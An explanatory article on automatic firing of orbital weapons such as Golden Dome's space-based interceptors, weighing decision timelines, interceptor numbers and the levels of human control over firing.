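# Automatic firing of weapons in orbit: protection for the platforms and the loss of human control

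## What is an orbital weapon, and what would it mean for one to fire automatically?

An orbital weapon is a device in Earth orbit built to damage missiles, satellites or targets on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on such weapons during the Cold War. Interest revived in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the missile defence programme Golden Dome, which may include thousands of small rockets in orbit to hit missiles in flight. An orbital weapon fires automatically when a computer fires it under rules people wrote beforehand, without waiting for a person to approve the shot.

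Supporters of automatic firing argue that a missile may be within reach for only a few minutes, and that finding it takes up much of that time. They add that the platform, meaning the satellite that carries the weapon or the sensors it depends on, is easy to find and may have to defend itself at short notice. Opponents answer that a computer with authority to fire may one day fire at the wrong target, possibly one belonging to a nuclear power.

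### The main kinds

Most current work concerns the space-based interceptor, a small rocket that destroys a missile by colliding with it. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), Aaron Stein, Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues describe satellites that ram ballistic missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines still burn. A missile at that stage is one large object with a bright exhaust. Later it can release warheads and decoys, which the defender has to tell apart. The US Space Force is nonetheless paying for work on later interception as well. *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) lists three designs: one that strikes inside the atmosphere soon after launch, one that strikes just above it, and one for the long middle stretch of the flight.

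Lasers would do the same job with heat. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, note that a laser has to stay on its target for seconds before turning to another, so a salvo of missiles could overwhelm it. At lower power, a laser can dazzle a satellite's cameras. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, places "directed energy" (lasers and similar beams) in a second stage of the programme due by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026).

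Other weapons work by getting close to a satellite. Starting in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union tested one that manoeuvred alongside its target and exploded. Newer spacecraft can release smaller satellites to approach a target, or take hold of another spacecraft and move it. The same equipment has peaceful uses. The American company Northrop Grumman moved a satellite this way on a civil mission in 2020, and China did so in 2022.

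An armed escort would stay near a valuable satellite and jam, block or shoot at whatever came too close. Of these weapons it has the most obviously defensive purpose, but an escort able to disable an attacker could also disable a satellite that posed no threat. Interceptors raise the same difficulty, since a rocket that can hit a missile in space may also be able to hit a spacecraft.

### Why the platforms are exposed

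A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly eight kilometres a second and circles the Earth in about an hour and a half. This speed does not protect it, because gravity fixes its path, and an observer who has measured the orbit can calculate the satellite's position hours ahead. The satellite can change its orbit only by burning fuel that it usually cannot replace.

Speed also makes armour nearly useless. The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so one kilogram of metal striking at eight kilometres a second delivers 32 million joules, more than seven times the energy in a kilogram of TNT. A shield against that would be very heavy and therefore expensive to launch.

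Companies now sell satellite tracking, and two firms have observed the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that in late October 2026 the satellite fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, in the first publicly known test of its kind. According to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026), radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs showed small changes in the satellite's altitude around that time, and the American firm Vantor photographed it from about 50 kilometres away and could make out what it believes are movable thrusters.

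Working out what a satellite is doing is much harder than tracking it. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reported that civilian observers missed the October test and went back to their data only after the news broke. LeoLabs then found slight anomalies on 2 September and 27 October, but said it lacked the evidence to link them clearly to a weapons test. A computer guarding a nearby satellite would have had to interpret the same faint movements as they happened.

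Missile defence has a further weakness. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the planet while the launch sites they guard against stay put, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far away to stop a launch. In Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares cost estimates for the US Congress, estimated that the harder case of ten intercontinental missiles launched almost together would require about 7,800 satellites.

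Those satellites would also have to fly low, where thin air drags on them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the budget office assumed they could fall and burn up within five years, which would mean replacing more than 1,500 a year. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objected that the office had to guess the number and types of interceptor. Whatever the exact number, only a few interceptors would be overhead when an attacker launched its missiles. The attacker could calculate in advance which ones those would be, and would need to disable only them to open a gap.

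### The steps between seeing and shooting

A decision to fire in orbit has six steps, and computers are much better at some of them than at others.

| Step | What has to be settled | What a computer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Has something launched, or changed course? | Pick out an exhaust plume or a shift in orbit faster than a person can |
| Track | Where is it, and where will it be? | Nearly all of the work, which is calculation |
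| Identify | Is it a missile, a decoy, debris or a satellite? | Compare it with known objects; a new or disguised object may defeat the comparison |
| Judge intent | Is this an attack, a test, an accident or an innocent approach? | Apply a substitute rule, such as "it is heading for our territory" |
| Authorise | Does the holder of release authority, the right to order a weapon to fire, want this shot? | Check whether conditions that a person set earlier now hold |
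| Fire | Which weapon takes which target, and did it hit? | Assign the weapons, guide them and assess the result |

Engineers' lists of the steps in an interception tend to leave out the two that are hardest to automate, which are judging intent and getting permission to fire. CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense* divides an interception into eight parts, from detection and classification to assessing whether the shot worked, and includes neither. That is reasonable in a description of how an interceptor works, which can assume that the war has begun, but it leaves out the case in which nobody yet knows whether it has.

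Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome and write partly from inside the industry, argue that defences tend to fail after detection. In December 2023 drones flew over an air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish what they were for, and nobody there had the authority to act. The following month an attack drone reached Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning, and killed three American soldiers. These were slow aircraft near the ground, so they are imperfect guides to orbit. But the problems lay in judging intent, having the authority to act and identifying the aircraft, and better sensors alone would not obviously have solved them.

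In a large attack, the final step would require the defender to match interceptors to missiles within seconds. Hundreds of missiles might rise at once, several interceptors might be able to reach each one, and the defender would also have to set aside decoys and debris. Few people dispute that a computer should do this matching, but there is disagreement about whether a person must first give approval, and for what.

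### Levels of human control

With a human in the loop, the computer may find the target, recommend a weapon and aim it, but a person must approve each shot. With a human on the loop, the computer fires unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the computer fires and nobody can intervene.

The boundaries between these levels are not always firm. If the person on the loop has only two seconds to object, or has lost the radio link to the satellite, the system effectively has no person on the loop. A system may also move between levels. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose how much of the process to automate, "from none to fully automated".

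"Hair-trigger" has a more specific meaning than "automatic". A weapon is on a hair-trigger when it needs only slight evidence to fire, when little time passes between the evidence and the shot, and when the authority to fire has already been given. These conditions can vary independently. Suppose an interceptor fires by itself, but only after two different kinds of sensor confirm that a missile is heading for a city. The interceptor is automatic, but because it requires strong evidence, it is not on a hair-trigger, even if its delay is very short. A weapon is on a hair-trigger without being automatic if an officer has standing orders to fire it at the first radar contact.

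Predelegation means giving the authority to act in advance, for use when stated conditions are met. Gopalaswamy and Dant recommend the example of Israel's Home Front Command, whose alarms can sound within seconds of a radar detection because officials wrote the rules beforehand. The example shows that organisations can prepare and rehearse such rules. But how dangerous predelegation is depends on what the system does when it is wrong. A mistaken shot in orbit may destroy another country's spacecraft, whereas a false alarm sends people to a shelter unnecessarily.

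### Firing at missiles and firing in self-defence

An orbital weapon may fire at a missile heading for a target on Earth, or at something that threatens the platform itself. People often treat these uses as the same when they debate automation, but the case for automating each is different.

The case for firing quickly is stronger in missile defense. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that an intercontinental missile's boost phase lasts three to five minutes and that one warhead over a large city could kill a million people. The missile is also fairly easy to see because its engines produce a bright plume, but the plume does not show whether the missile is part of an attack. To a distant sensor, the plume of the missile that China launched as a test target in October 2026 would have looked much like that of a missile used in an attack.

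The time available for self-defence varies widely. A rocket fired from the ground can reach low orbit in minutes, whereas a hostile satellite may take days to close in, which leaves time for people to confer and even telephone its owner. The evidence is also usually poorer. An approaching satellite may be an attacker, an inspector taking photographs, a repair craft or a piece of equipment out of control, and all of these can follow the same path. One common proposal is a keep-out zone, a declared region around a satellite that others are warned not to enter. A computer can measure whether an object has entered the zone, but entry is only an indirect sign of hostile intent.

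Holding fire too long also has less serious consequences in self-defence than in missile defence. The platform may be lost, but that is a smaller loss than a city and perhaps a tolerable one in a constellation of thousands. The exception is an attack on many platforms at once that clears the way for missiles. Defending the platforms is then part of missile defence, and the argument for a fast response depends largely on the need to stop the missiles.

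### From the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

American planners were considering interceptors in orbit by about 1960. Project BAMBI (Ballistic Missile Boost Intercept) was a plan for 30-ton satellites that would launch interceptors over Soviet territory. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned the development and testing of space-based defences.

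President Ronald Reagan reopened the matter on 23 March 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The plans that followed were more modest. According to CSIS, the first phase called for about 1,000 interceptors on the ground and one or several thousand in space, meant to stop 40 per cent of the first wave of Soviet missiles. That would have disrupted an attack on American missile silos but left cities vulnerable. Fuller protection depended on lasers and other beams that SDI's planners did not expect to prove feasible by the early 1990s.

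The early designs grouped interceptors aboard large carrier satellites, which would have been attractive targets. In the late 1980s, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California instead proposed Brilliant Pebbles, a system of thousands of small interceptors, each orbiting separately with its own sensors and computer. Destroying one would barely weaken the rest, and none would need a central satellite to direct it. People would decide when to activate the constellation, and the interceptors would then find and chase missiles by themselves. Much of the present argument already applied to this design, which dispersed the interceptors to help the system survive an attack and accepted that each would act more independently.

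Under President George H. W. Bush, the goal of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) shrank to stopping an accidental launch or a limited attack of up to 200 warheads, and the Clinton administration ended Brilliant Pebbles in 1993. The American Institute of Physics noted in its coverage of Trump's January 2025 order that studies since 1983 have repeatedly judged space-based interceptors and lasers infeasible because of their size, their cost and the ease of countering them. Trump instead wrote in the order that SDI had produced many advances and "was canceled before its goal could be realized". The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was no longer an obstacle, since the United States had left it in 2002.

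The order stated that space-based interceptors "shall" form part of the new system, but by April 2026 that commitment had softened. Guetlein told a congressional hearing that he would not produce boost-phase interceptors if they proved too expensive or impossible to build in quantity, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026). The article added that many outside analysts now expect the technology itself to work, which leaves cost as the main doubt.

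### The position in December 2026

On 14 September 2026 Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, announced that American "space control weapons" were already in orbit and could protect the country's armed forces from attack. Smith (2026), in *Meink: U.S. Has Orbiting Space Control Weapons*, pointed out that no American official had said so publicly before. Meink would not tell reporters what type of weapons they were or whether they had been tested. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, found no indication of how many there were or when they were launched.

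Hindustan Times' *US says it has weapons in orbit* explains that "space control" includes both radio jamming, which stops when the jammer is switched off, and permanent damage. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which tracks such weapons, wondered in a post on X whether Meink meant jammers, and told Smith that she assumes the United States has them, as Russia and China do. If Meink did mean jammers, the American weapons now in orbit may not fire projectiles. He did not say in his statement how much of their operation is automatic.

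On 5 December, Admiral Samuel Paparo, the senior American commander in the Pacific, publicly confirmed the Chinese test and called it brazen, according to a Reuters report published by Arab News as *China's 'brazen' weapon test lifts veil on space warfare, US admiral says* (2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit the missile. At the same event, Meink acknowledged that the United States had carried out its own tests involving space-based weapons, again without details, according to the New York Times account relayed in Republic World's *China Tests Space-Based Weapon To Intercept Ground-Launched Missile*.

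The American interceptor programme is still at the prototype stage. In April 2026 the Space Force named 12 companies, including Lockheed Martin, SpaceX and Anduril, that hold agreements together worth up to $3.2 billion. The companies pay for much of the work themselves and compete for prizes at four "gates": testing components on the ground, having a craft ready for space, proving that it works there, and proving that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. In August Guetlein said that all 12 had passed the first gate and would continue. But on 30 November Bloomberg reported that officials had since dropped several firms from parts of the contest because of weak results at that gate. According to Reuters' summary, published by CNA as *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*, SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems are no longer in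 the group writing the software to control the armed satellites, though SpaceX can still compete to build hardware.

That software would make any automatic decision to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant complained in October that the government's awards had bought interceptors, spacecraft and launches, but no rule for connecting a sensor to a weapon. The software contest suggests that they overstated the gap. Still, code that can control a constellation does not settle when it may fire, and the Pentagon has not published a policy on that for the interceptors.

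Flight tests should begin in 2027. The Space Force intends to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, but Breaking Defense reported that, under its plan for the prize contest, the first actual interception attempts would take place in June 2029. The cost is also uncertain. The Pentagon expects Golden Dome to cost about $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that fully carries out Trump's order. Interceptors in orbit would account for 60 per cent of that estimate. Guetlein says he will decide whether to put the interceptors into production only after the companies have passed all four gates.

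## How much time is there to decide whether to fire?

The time to decide is what remains of a missile's boost phase after subtracting the time needed to detect the launch, work out the missile's course and fly an interceptor to it. A missile that burns quickly may leave no time. There is more time if the missile burns for longer or an interceptor happens to be closer, and a defender can gain time by putting more interceptors in orbit.

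### The budget for firing at missiles

The American Physical Society based its 2025 estimates on two North Korean missiles. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for 289 seconds, while the newer Hwasong-18 burns solid fuel for about 170 seconds.

The defender cannot use the whole burn. Warning satellites look for the heat of the exhaust, which cloud can hide until the rocket has climbed about seven kilometres. A solid-fuel missile climbs faster, so a satellite can detect it about 30 seconds after launch, compared with 45 seconds for a liquid-fuel one. The satellites must then track the bright spot for another 15 or 20 seconds to confirm that it is a large rocket and see roughly where it is heading. The defender therefore has no firing solution, meaning a course that should bring an interceptor to the missile, until 45 seconds after launch for the Hwasong-18 and 65 seconds for the Hwasong-15. The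 Society notes that *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a study by the National Research Council of the US National Academies, found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor any earlier.

The available time also runs out before the engines stop, because a missile that has nearly finished burning may already be fast enough to carry its warhead to an American city. The Society estimates that an interceptor based in orbit would have to hit a Hwasong-15 by 285 seconds and a Hwasong-18 by 165 seconds. Both deadlines would have to be ten seconds earlier to protect cities in the northern United States, and 20 to 25 seconds earlier to protect Alaska.

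Subtracting the time of the firing solution from the deadline leaves 220 seconds for the liquid-fuel missile and 120 seconds for the solid-fuel one. The interceptor's flight and any decision must both fit within that time.

### A worked example

The Society assumes an interceptor that accelerates at an average of 10 g, or about 98 metres per second every second, up to a speed of 4 kilometres a second. It takes 41 seconds to reach that speed and covers 82 kilometres on the way. At full speed it would have covered twice as much, so the slow start costs about 20 seconds. For any distance beyond 82 kilometres:

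flight time in seconds = (distance in kilometres ÷ 4) + 20

When the interceptor leaves the platform, it keeps the platform's velocity of nearly eight kilometres a second. The relevant distance is therefore between the missile and the place the platform will have reached at the moment of collision.

Suppose North Korea launches a Hwasong-18 and the nearest interceptor has 300 kilometres to cover. The flight takes 75 + 20 = 95 seconds. The interceptor has to arrive by second 165, so it has to leave by second 70. The firing solution is ready at second 45, which leaves 25 seconds to decide.

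The result of this calculation varies widely with the distance and the missile. The last column of the table uses a case from Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, in which a solid-fuel missile launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle with a burn of only 150 seconds. Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, chaired the Society's 2025 study group.

| Distance the interceptor must cover | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | Russian missile aimed at Seattle (solid fuel) |
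|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 150 s to decide | 50 s | 35 s |
| 300 km | 125 s | 25 s | 10 s |
| 400 km | 100 s | 0 s | too late |
| 600 km | 50 s | too late | too late |
| 800 km | 0 s | too late | too late |

The Society gives a longer reach for the liquid-fuel case, about 1,000 kilometres, which would add about 50 seconds to each entry in that column. The figure of 800 kilometres used here follows from the Society's figures for speed and acceleration, and better fits its estimates of the number of interceptors.

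A person would have only part of this time to weigh whether to fire, because the Society's "decision time" also covers checking whether the launch is a spoof or some other kind of missile, and settling doubts about whether the defence is working properly. Lamb estimates that it would usually take 30 seconds or more just to establish that a rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attacking course.

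### What thirty seconds costs

An interceptor's reach shrinks by four kilometres for every second the defender waits to fire, so a 30-second pause shortens it by 120 kilometres. Against the Hwasong-15, the reach falls from 800 kilometres to 680, which is tolerable. Against the Hwasong-18, it falls from 400 kilometres to 280. Because the area an interceptor covers depends on the square of its reach, each one then covers only about half as much of the Earth, and the defender needs about twice as many.

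The Society's own estimates show the same pattern. To have an interceptor always within reach of a single Hwasong-15, the defender needs at least 400 in orbit if they fire almost automatically, and 500 if the system allows 30 seconds to decide. For a single Hwasong-18, allowing those 30 seconds raises the number from 1,600 to 3,600. The number more than doubles partly because an interceptor uses some of its reach to descend to the missile's altitude. For ten Hwasong-18s launched in quick succession, the number rises from 16,000 to 36,000.

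Allowing thirty seconds for a decision therefore requires 100 extra interceptors against one liquid-fuel missile and 2,000 against one solid-fuel missile. At the prices the Society used, roughly $20 million to $32 million for each interceptor in orbit, 2,000 more would cost $40 billion to $65 billion. The Society drew those prices from older estimates and thinks cheaper launches could cut them by a factor of ten or more, which would also make it cheaper to allow time for a human decision. The lack of time is partly a result of how many interceptors a government is willing to buy, which is an underrated point in the debate about automation.

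The number of interceptors needed depends heavily on how long the missile burns. In an earlier study for the Society, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems* (2004, first released in 2003), Barton, Falcone and colleagues estimated that defending against a liquid-fuel missile that burned for 240 seconds would take about 700 interceptors with no decision time and 1,200 with 30 seconds. The Hwasong-15 burns for 49 seconds longer, which reduces those numbers to 400 and 500.

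But an attacker can choose a missile with a shorter burn. North Korea has since added one that burns for two minutes less, and Lamb warns that designers could shorten the burn further to defeat interceptors. With a burn of 120 seconds and the other assumptions unchanged, an interceptor fired without delay would reach only about 200 kilometres.

Faster interceptors partly solve this problem. In the 2003 study, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire at a solid-fuel missile, raising interceptor speed from 4 to 5 kilometres a second cut the number needed from 3,600 to 2,600. But each interceptor then had to carry much more fuel, so the total mass in orbit went up.

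### How firm are these numbers?

Barton and colleagues concluded that in most situations the defender would have to fire within a few seconds of confirming the launch, so the decision would be almost automatic. They also found that a rocket carrying a satellite and a missile carrying a warhead can look alike for longer than the defender can wait. In those cases the defender would have to shoot at every rocket not identified as harmless before launch, and would have no time for a second shot if the first missed.

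Dean Wilkening, a physicist who had made his own study of boost-phase defence, praised the Society's study but called its overall assessment "somewhat pessimistic", especially about solid-fuel missiles (*Boost-Phase Missile Defense Debate Continues*, 2004). One difference was in the tracking. *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (Williams and Dahlgren, 2022), a comparison of earlier studies for CSIS, lists his estimates for satellites with infrared sensors. They add up to a firing solution after 37 seconds for a solid-fuel missile and 48 for a liquid-fuel one, which is 8 and 17 seconds sooner than the Society's figures. The extra eight seconds for a solid-fuel missile would help, but the decision to fire would still have to be automatic.

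A larger disagreement concerns when the available time ends. Williams and Dahlgren cite studies by the RAND Corporation and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, suggesting that an interception might still work up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, because the missile needs time to release its decoys and begin to manoeuvre. Another 100 seconds would nearly double the 120 available against a Hwasong-18. Barton and colleagues expected almost no gain, since a missile could release its warhead and decoys within perhaps a second of burning out. Both could be right about different missiles. But a defender would be unwise to rely on the extra time, because an attacker who knew about it would have a strong reason to make missiles release their decoys sooner.

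The Society also mentions improved satellites and machine learning as possible ways to estimate a missile's course sooner, but says that nobody has yet quantified the gain. At most, they could recover part of the first 45 or 65 seconds.

Interceptors designed for the middle of a missile's flight leave more time to decide. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile from North Korea to the continental United States. Michael Griffin, a former under secretary of defense for research, allowed 10 to 20 minutes for interception in a discussion published as the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*. An interceptor like the one in the worked example would need about four and a half minutes to cover 1,000 kilometres, which would leave roughly 5 to 15 minutes. Some of that would be spent telling warheads from decoys, but five minutes is enough for a person to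 read a report, question it and telephone someone.

### The budget for self-defence

When the platform itself is the target, the time to decide depends mainly on where the attack starts. The estimates below are rough, and those for weapons fired in orbit assume the same interceptor as before.

A rocket from the ground gives the most warning. If it burns for 50 seconds and reaches 4 kilometres a second, it needs about 165 seconds to climb to a platform 500 kilometres up. Detecting and tracking it would take 45 seconds, if the Society's figure for a solid-fuel missile applies. The platform should hit the rocket, say, ten seconds before impact, when it is about 80 kilometres away, and an interceptor needs 41 seconds to travel that far. That leaves 165 − 45 − 10 − 41 = 69 seconds to decide whether to fire. For part of that time, nobody would know whether the rocket was heading for the platform,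 another satellite or a city.

An attack from a satellite already close by leaves far less time. If the satellite fires an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g from 50 kilometres away, about the distance from which Vantor photographed Shiyan-33, the interceptor arrives in 32 seconds. From 10 kilometres it takes 14 seconds, and from one kilometre 4.5 seconds. The defender has less time to decide, because its own shot also has to travel. To hit an interceptor launched from 10 kilometres away while it is still one kilometre off, the platform would have to notice the attack and fire within nine seconds.

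No person could reliably decide that quickly if the whole question were left until the satellite fired. But the satellite may spend days closing in, and people can use that time to decide what the platform should do if the satellite does fire.

Light crosses 1,000 kilometres in about three thousandths of a second, so the first sign of a laser attack is the beam itself. A computer could immediately close a shutter over a camera, which harms nobody and needs no release authority. Returning fire could not prevent a flash that blinds a sensor immediately, and could at best cut short an attack that needs several seconds to burn through something.

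### Signal delay

Sending the question to a person on the ground adds very little delay. A radio message from a platform in low orbit takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach a command post through a relay satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where satellites keep pace with the turning Earth. The answer takes as long again. Relays in low orbit can be even quicker. The interceptor in the worked example loses two kilometres of reach during the half-second round trip and 120 kilometres during 30 seconds of deliberation.

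The half-second delay in the link matters at very close range, where a shot from one kilometre takes only 4.5 seconds to arrive. Everywhere else, the time is spent gathering and weighing evidence, so moving the person nearer to the weapon or speeding up the link would gain almost nothing. Losing the link is a much more serious problem, because an enemy who jams it can stop the person's decision from reaching the weapon at all.

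### Do the timelines rule people out?

In the same August 2025 discussion as Griffin, Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, argued that the timelines allow only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control", with no human in or on the loop. Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*, reported her argument as a break with the image of generals in bunkers watching wall-sized screens.

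Porter's argument rests on the complexity of a large attack as well as its speed. Existing American defences against long-range missiles are designed to stop a few launched by a country such as North Korea, and she accepted that 20 minutes per missile gives a person plenty of time to decide. China or Russia could launch many at once. The defence would then have to match many sensors to many interceptors while the enemy jammed its communications, fed it false data and launched decoys. Parts of the network would drop out without notice. No command centre would have a complete picture in real time, so each part would have to act on the information it had. Porter wanted the Pentagon to begin experiments soon that left people out of the decision, even when there was time to include them, to break the dependence on human approval.

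The description of the battle is persuasive, and Griffin agreed with Porter about automation. The timing she offered as proof is weaker. It came from a defence against hypersonic gliders, which fly fast and manoeuvre within the atmosphere. An interceptor chasing a glider receives outside updates on the target's position until its own sensor takes over, and Porter put the gap between the last update and the sensor taking over at less than about seven seconds. Because the interceptor is already in flight by then, her figure shows that a person cannot help to steer it, which hardly anyone proposes. It doesn't show how long a person had before the launch.

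The boost phase would have given her a better example, since it can leave no time to decide. But Griffin told the same audience that going after boosters from orbit is "basically a fool's errand", because any given interceptor has less than a 1 per cent chance of being close enough. He preferred to intercept missiles in the middle of their flight, when there are minutes to decide. If the Pentagon followed his advice, the argument from lack of time would be much weaker, though Porter's point about numbers and broken links would remain.

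In a large attack, no person could check every pairing of interceptor and target to approve each shot. But a person needs to answer only one or two questions, chiefly whether this is an attack and whether the country wants to fire. Someone can answer those once for the whole engagement and leave the pairing to the computer.

Suppose ten Hwasong-18s launch at 20-second intervals, every interceptor is at the limit of its reach, and an officer takes 60 seconds after the first firing solution to approve the engagement. The first three missiles escape. The interceptors fire at the other seven immediately, because the approval is already in place when the firing solutions for those missiles arrive. If the officer had to spend a minute on each missile, all ten would escape.

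Three missiles would still be a catastrophe if they carried nuclear warheads, and an attacker could launch all ten together. Approval during the attack would therefore often come too late to stop missiles in the boost phase, so it has to be given beforehand. The National Research Council reached this conclusion in 2012 about interceptors based on land, at sea or in the air. It wrote that the commander on the spot would need authorisation from the national leadership to fire as soon as the sensors detected a hostile missile. It added in a footnote that limits on range would defeat such a defence even if permission came without delay. Interceptors in orbit avoid the geographical limits, but the defence needs the large numbers of them already described.

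The Kinetic Energy Interceptor, a ground-based American rocket that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009, shows what advance approval might look like. According to the National Research Council, its commander would have received rules of engagement from a higher headquarters. When the military expected combat, those rules would have been "Weapons Free" (permission to fire). Satellites would then have reported a missile launch straight to the battery, whose control system would have assessed and classified the threat and launched an interceptor.

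Under such rules a person decides that the situation is dangerous enough, and the computer decides that a particular rocket is a target. The person still makes a real decision, but makes it before anybody has seen the launch. This works best in a crisis that builds over days. It suits peacetime much less well, because an unannounced rocket is then more likely to be carrying a satellite than a warhead. To stop a single solid-fuel missile fired without warning, a defender would have to keep the permission in force all the time or pay for enough interceptors to allow a pause. Otherwise the defender would have to let the missile finish its boost and try to stop it during the 20 minutes that follow.

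## Would automatic firing help platforms in orbit survive an attack?

The case for automatic self-defence fire concerns the survival of the platform itself. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

- A platform in orbit is exposed, because an enemy can track it and calculate where it will be.
- Some attacks would leave a person too little time to decide.
- A platform that shoots back at once survives more often than one that waits.
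- Therefore a computer should make the decision to fire.

Few people dispute that platforms are exposed. The type of attack determines whether a person would be too slow to respond and whether shooting back would help. If both are true of some attacks, that can justify automatic fire only against those attacks, and only if nothing less dangerous would protect the platform equally well.

### A worked example

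The numbers in this example do not describe a real weapon. The platform has W seconds of warning before a single attacker destroys it, unless it hits the attacker first. Deciding to fire takes d seconds. The platform carries five shots, each of which takes 10 seconds and has a 0.6 probability of hitting.

number of shots = (W − d) ÷ 10, rounded down, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 5

The platform is lost only if every shot misses, so its chance of surviving after n shots is 1 − 0.4ⁿ. The table is based on assumed decision times of 45 seconds for a person and 2 seconds for a computer.

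| Warning (W) | Person: shots | Person: chance of survival | Computer: shots | Computer: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 54 s | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 60 s | 1 | 0.60 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 75 s | 3 | 0.94 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 600 s | 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0.99 |

Automatic firing helps only when the warning lasts between 12 seconds, when the computer gets its first shot, and 95 seconds, when the person gets all five. This range also depends on how well people have prepared. With 60 seconds of warning, an officer who already knew the situation and needed only 15 seconds would get four shots, for a survival chance of 0.97. That would remove most of the computer's advantage at that warning time.

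Some plausible attacks fall inside the band and some outside it. Suppose both sides use the 10 g interceptor described earlier, and the platform's last shot has to hit while the attacking weapon is still one kilometre away. A rocket from the ground takes about two and a half minutes to reach a platform 500 kilometres up. Even if detection and tracking took 45 seconds and a person took another 45 to decide, the platform could fire all five shots, so automation would add nothing. The earlier estimate left only 69 seconds because it required a hit about 80 kilometres away. Under that rule, the platform would get three shots with a person deciding and have a 0.94 chance of surviving, compared with 0.99 if a computer decided. If a satellite attacks from 50 kilometres away, the platform has only about 27 seconds in which to start firing, even with the one-kilometre limit. A computer could fire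 three times in that window, but a person could not fire at all, so automation raises the chance of survival from zero to 0.94. If the attack came from 10 kilometres away, the computer would get one shot, and from one kilometre it would get no useful shot.

Automatic firing therefore helps most against a satellite that has already come close, but that is also the kind of attack people are most likely to have had days to prepare for.

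The formula probably overstates how well the computer would protect the platform. It treats the shots as independent, but several may miss for the same reason, such as a decoy that fools the platform's sensor each time. In the extreme case, the only uncertainty is whether the sensor has picked out the real attacker. If the chance of that is 0.6, five shots have the same 0.6 chance of hitting the attacker as one. The formula also assumes that any hit saves the platform, though fragments of the interceptor could still hit it. An interceptor launched from 50 kilometres away would be closing at about three kilometres a second when it was one kilometre away. If the platform destroyed it there, the fragments would arrive a third of a second later.

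### What shooting back can and cannot stop

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology, examined the survival of satellites twice during the Strategic Defense Initiative. *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) concluded that shooting back could protect satellites against some weapons, for example if the defender's weapon had the longer reach. Shooting back would be useless against a space mine, a satellite that follows its target closely and explodes on command. The explosion does its damage almost instantly and destroys the mine too, so the defender gets no warning and has nothing left to shoot at. A laser that kills with a single pulse gives no warning either. In both cases W is practically zero, so a faster decision would not help.

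The defender could destroy the mine before it explodes, but that means shooting first at an object that has so far only followed the platform. Even this may fail if the mine is salvage-fused, meaning that it is set to explode when something attacks or disturbs it.

Salvage-fusing, which makes a weapon go off when struck, is a kind of automatic fire adopted for protection, since it gives an enemy less to gain by attacking. In the same 1985 study, the Office of Technology Assessment warned that even an intelligent trigger could not always tell attacks from natural disturbances. A meteoroid might set off one weapon, whose explosion or shot might set off others, until the chain reaction had destroyed every satellite within reach. Faster and more independent triggers would leave people less chance to interrupt the sequence.

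The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) examined the question for an actual plan in which a few hundred carrier satellites would each hold about ten interceptors. The carriers could fire these at missiles or at weapons attacking the defence. The Department of Defense would not clear the chapters on survivability for publication, so the public version gives their conclusions without the analysis.

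The main danger it identified was a nuclear-armed rocket fired from the ground. The warhead could damage a satellite from so far away that it might not need a homing sensor, leaving the defender nothing to jam. The Soviet Union could also send up several decoys among the warheads, which would probably exhaust the carriers' ability to shoot back unless the defence could tell decoys from warheads extremely quickly. A computer is plainly the right tool for that sorting, but if the sorting fails, deciding to fire 43 seconds earlier would only make the carriers run out of ammunition sooner.

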